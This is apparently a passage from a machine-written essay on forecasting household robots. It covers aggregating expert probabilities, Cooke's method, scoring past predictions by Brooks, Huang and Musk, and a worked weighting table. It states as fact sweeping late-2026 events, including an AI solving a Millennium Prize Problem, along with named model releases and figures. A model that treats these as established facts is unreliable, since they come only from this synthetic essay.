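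Brooks's "no earlier than" dates are even harder to convert. He expects no affordable robot that can get around almost any American home before 2035. Suppose this means a 10% chance by then, counting from the start of 2026. The median is 2085 if the chance is the same every year, but 2049 if the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily. Giving probabilities for two dates is therefore much more informative than giving one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting the researchers' view this way, as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that machines could do all tasks or occupations.

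Forecasts also change as time passes, even without any news. In 2016, AI researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. It did not arrive by 2025, so we have to drop that 10% and scale the other 90% up to 100%. The new median is the year by which the old forecast gave a 10 + 90/2 = 55% chance, which is after 2061. The median of 2047 in a later forecast therefore reflects news that more than offset this shift.

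News can also make a forecast out of date within months. The Metaculus estimate for a cheap robot that learns from video rose from 45% to 74% between November 2025 and July 2026. The odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) rose from 0.82 to 2.85, a factor of about 3.5.

### How wording moves answers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave survey respondents descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The average expert answered 23%. The panel's report presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the blogger titotal pointed out that the experts had not estimated that chance.

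These are different quantities. In one of titotal's examples, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it comes, 49 of 57 members will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 13 will choose it anyway. The expected share is

(0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 ≈ 37%

LEAP scored answers by their squared error, so this expert should have answered 37%. To answer 23%, an expert with the same view of the panel would have to believe that rapid progress had almost no chance. Many respondents probably overlooked the difference, as one superforecaster admitted doing, so we don't know which question the 23% is an answer to.

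The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, corrected the report. It defended the question, arguing that the panel's choice can be checked in 2030, whereas people may never agree on how fast progress was. titotal accepts this but would also ask the experts for their own probabilities, which seems clearly better.

A commenter on titotal's post raised another problem with the scenarios. Even in the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Respondents who expected less had no scenario to choose, and the descriptions may have pulled their other answers towards faster progress. The commenter considers the slow scenario more optimistic than Metaculus, where the median forecast for a reliable and general household robot was 2032. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the scenario's robots are slower than most people, need a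 consistent environment and sometimes need help. But the objection to the choice of scenarios is still a good one.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose two experts agree on the event and the date, but one gives it a 10% chance by 2035 and the other 70%. The average is 40%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9, and 70% corresponds to odds of 7/3, so the calculation is

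√(1/9 × 7/3) ≈ 0.509

0.509 / (1 + 0.509) ≈ 34%

The average is right if the experts rely on rival theories and we can't tell which is true. For example, one expert might believe that robots can't become dexterous without a sense of touch, while the other believes that cameras and more data are enough. If each theory has a 50% chance of being true, the probability of the event is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%.

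The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if the experts share a theory and much the same evidence but have each somewhat misjudged how strong that evidence is. It also gives the same result whether we combine the forecasts before or after the experts update on news. If a new demonstration doubles both experts' odds, the geometric mean gives 50% either way. The average gives 50% if the experts update first, but 57% if we combine their forecasts first and then double the odds.

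Its weakness is that one extreme forecast can change the result greatly. If the first expert says 0.1% instead of 10%, the average falls from 40% to 35%, but the geometric mean falls from 34% to less than 5%. A single expert who says "never" would reduce it to zero, and surveys of AI researchers contain such answers.

Both formulas are too cautious if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts each start at 50%, then each finds evidence that quadruples the odds, so both forecast 80%. If they found the same evidence, the combined forecast should be 80%. If their evidence is independent, the odds should rise sixteenfold, making the combined forecast 94%.

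### Why a thousand experts may count as three

Most forecasters of robot progress watch the same demonstrations and read the same interviews, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If n experts have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts count as 2.7 and a thousand count as 3.3. More experts of the same kind would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/r. Someone with different information, such as a technician who repairs robot hands, may add more than another hundred machine-learning researchers.

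Forecasting methods can share sources too. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction platforms and models of computing power as independent, and consider their shared move towards earlier dates a stronger signal for that reason. But forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction platform, can read the surveys and the models before they answer, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

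### Cooke's method

Instead of guessing how good the experts are, organisers can test them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does this in four steps:

1. Each expert answers test questions to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them.
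2. The organisers count how many true answers fall into each of the four ranges between and beyond these values. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.
3. A statistical test gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This is the calibration score.
4. The organisers multiply it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.

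Suppose one expert's counts are 1, 4, 5 and 0, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. A second, overconfident expert has counts of 3, 2, 3 and 2 and a score of about 0.014. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first expert gets 96% of the weight and the second gets 4%. If the first expert gave a 10% chance by 2035 and the second gave 70%, the weighted average is 12%, compared with 40% with equal weights. If the forecasts were swapped, the weighted average would be 68%.

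For robots, the organisers could test forecasters by asking how many humanoids will ship next year, or how often a new model will succeed in unfamiliar homes. But experts who answer such questions well may be no better at forecasting 2040. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts about AI in 2025. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so such a test would not have helped much in choosing between early and late dates.

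### Robot forecasts that have come due

A fair score takes a forecaster's confidence into account. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Few people attach probabilities to their public forecasts about robots, though, so we can judge most of these forecasts only roughly.

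Some forecasts are too vague to tell us much about robot learning. Siegel (2015), in *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*, reported a forecast by the market researcher Juniper Research that over 10% of American households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from under 4%. A consumer robot can be a vacuum cleaner, so the forecast could have come true without any progress in robot learning. Siegel rightly asked at the time what the robots would really do.

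A Stanford study panel did better. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, noted that hundreds of laboratories had recently acquired cheap and safe robot arms. They expected the resulting research on handling objects to be applicable in homes "perhaps around 2025". That was about right, since Physical Intelligence tested its robots in unfamiliar homes in 2025. However, "perhaps" and "applicable" are vague enough that many other outcomes would also have fit the forecast.

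Brooks, a member of that panel, has graded his own predictions every year since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up well but were "a little too optimistic". For example, he thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house as early as 2025. Nobody has, and he now doubts that anyone will put such a robot to work this decade.

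Brooks's record is better than most, but the format of his predictions favours him. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens too soon, so a forecaster who said "not before 2100" about everything would have a perfect score today. In mid-2026, Brooks also marked two of his robot predictions for 2028 as correct 18 months early, because he saw no progress towards either. One was about robots that help old people to wash and get out of bed. He is probably right about both, but forecasters shouldn't judge their own predictions.

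Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made a forecast that may prove too optimistic. When asked in January 2026 how long humanoid robots would need to reach human-level ability, he answered, "This year" (TechSpot, 2026). With less than four weeks of the year left, no robot is close. In January 2025, he had said that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner. A year later it was "nearly here", according to the headline of Goldman's *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics* (2026).

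Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, have also been far too early. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* reports that in January 2025 he promised 10,000 robots that year. A year later, Tesla had several hundred in use, and Musk said they were mainly learning and did no productive work. At that time, Tesla expected limited sales to other businesses by late 2026.

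That date has slipped as well. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk now expects the first deliveries outside Tesla around the end of 2027. The robot's AI, hands and durability still need work. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Tesla has started production and that Musk hopes to be making 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. At that rate, Tesla would make about a million a year, which Musk had earlier thought it could do in 2027.

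Some forecasts were too pessimistic. Holson had to move his date for home robots earlier, and Physical Intelligence's robots did household tasks that Brooks had cited as examples of what robots couldn't do. But company heads have missed most of the dates they promised for products.

### Does the underestimate of AI carry over to robots?

Forecasts of AI software have mostly erred the other way. Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever the company heads promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

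Some of the errors were large. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to solve 32% of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

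Not all forecasts were too low. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming benchmark and underestimated progress on a test of computer security. They expected three AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

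AI researchers have made opposite errors about mathematics and laundry, which is the clearest reason not to move every robot forecast earlier. They expected a major mathematical result almost three decades later than it came, but the 2016 survey's date for folding laundry was too early. The forecasts came from different people in different years, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that a computer can try a proof millions of times and check each attempt, while a robot has to pick up every shirt, which wears out its fingers.

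Todd's findings apply only to a robot's software, which may still arrive sooner than roboticists expect. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that good enough software will exist by 2035 and a 40% chance that good enough hands and training data will, and treats the two as independent. The chance of both is then 20%. If the expert raises the software figure to 80% because of Todd's findings, the chance of both rises to 32%. Even if the software were certain to arrive by 2035, the chance of both would be only 40%, unless AI also sped up work on the hands and the data.

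### Whose forecasts deserve more weight

Sarma and colleagues say that AI researchers don't know forecasting, superforecasters don't know AI, and nobody has an empirical basis for weighting one group's forecasts against the other's. This is largely true of forecasts for the distant future. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

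For AI in general, the choice between experts and superforecasters matters little at the moment, because LEAP's two groups gave median dates for AGI only three years apart. Forecasts can vary much more within a group. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

How a survey recruits its participants can affect its forecasts more than their occupations do. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters came mostly through a newsletter and posts on X by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the median in the 2023 survey of researchers, which used the same definition, was 2047. AI progress between the two surveys may explain some of this 17-year gap, but selection is the more likely reason for most of it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people who are optimistic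 about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. The same is presumably true of roboticists.

Roboticists have the most relevant knowledge, since they know why a gripper fails. The Stanford panel's forecast and Brooks's scorecard are modest evidence in their favour, though the two successes are not fully independent because Brooks contributed to both. Roboticists may know less about the general AI models that have started to control robots, where recent progress has surprised people.

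Superforecasters have the best evidence of general skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, though 300 days is still much shorter than a decade. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust slightly. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be why they keep underestimating AI, where simple extrapolations of big trends have worked better. Their approach might work well in robotics, where many promises have failed, but nobody has tested this over a long period.

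Company heads see results before anyone else, and Todd's scores suggest that we should take their forecasts about software seriously. The records of Musk and Huang justify much less trust in their dates for robots. Both also gain from optimism, because Musk sells robots and Huang sells the chips that train and run them. Their statements against their own interest are more useful. Huang admitted that robots need a sense of touch and that building a hand is hard, and Musk called the hand the main hardware problem. This problem is probably real, since both men have good reason to play it down.

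A company's spending is a better signal than its promises, because a bad investment costs it money. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest most in AI also make many of the boldest forecasts, so the spending isn't independent evidence. A firm may also invest because it fears a competitor, even if it doubts that success is near.

AI systems have recently become serious forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the best systems had matched superforecasters. These systems are also cheaper and can explain their reasoning.

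Astral Codex Ten lists several reasons for caution about AI forecasters. They have also underestimated AI progress. When the institute tested them about a year ago, they were much worse at conditional questions, such as what will happen to robots if AI takes over AI research. Nobody knows how good they are at long-range forecasts. They also learn from the same articles as everyone else, so adding an AI's forecast to a group of human forecasts may add little information. They deserve about as much weight as superforecasters on questions about next year's robots, but no more than a small share for 2035 or later, because they have no record of forecasting that far ahead.

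### A worked weighting

Suppose we want the probability that by the end of 2035 some robot can do most household work without help. Four forecasts can serve as inputs, after some rough conversions:

- Levine's median, given in 2025, was 2030. If the chance is the same every year, half of the remaining probability falls in the next five years, which gives 75% by 2035.
- The Metaculus median was August 2032, with a range up to June 2038. If the range covers the middle half of the forecast, the probability by the end of 2035 is about 65%.
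- In 2023, AI researchers expected a robot that can wire a house in 17 years. This is a different job but a comparably hard one. With a constant yearly chance, it gives about 40%.
- Brooks expects robots in use to remain far less dexterous than people beyond 2036. He gives no probability, so the 5% used here is a guess at what he would say.

The table combines them with four sets of weights.

| Reason for the weights | Levine | Metaculus | AI researchers | Brooks | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
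|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to prefer anyone | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 46% | 40% |
| Levine and Metaculus share sources, so they share one vote | 17% | 17% | 33% | 33% | 38% | 30% |
| Records on AI software matter most | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 56% | 54% |
| Records on robots matter most | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 31% | 21% |

The average ranges from 31% to 56%, depending on the weights. The weights in the last two rows are probably too extreme, because neither record is good enough to justify giving one forecaster four or five times the weight of another.

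The average also seems the better formula here because it suits cases where forecasters hold rival theories, as Levine and Brooks do about what robots need. The geometric mean depends too much on the guess at Brooks's probability. If that were 1% instead of 5%, the geometric mean with equal weights would fall from 40% to 31%, while the average would fall by only one point.

All four forecasts also predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If this and other recent news should double the odds, the equal-weight average rises from 46% to 63%. The Metaculus forecast for robots that learn from video shifted more than that, but its question was much easier, so doubling the odds here may be too much.

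The forecasts are about housework, but human-level learning also limits how much practice the robot gets. We therefore also need to estimate the chance that a robot that can do most housework by 2035 learns new tasks about as quickly as a person. None of the four forecasters has estimated this. If we assume 60%, the equal-weight average of 46% becomes 28%. With 40% it would be 18%, and with 80% it would be 37%. This range is wider than the 19% to 33% we get by keeping 60% and changing the weights.
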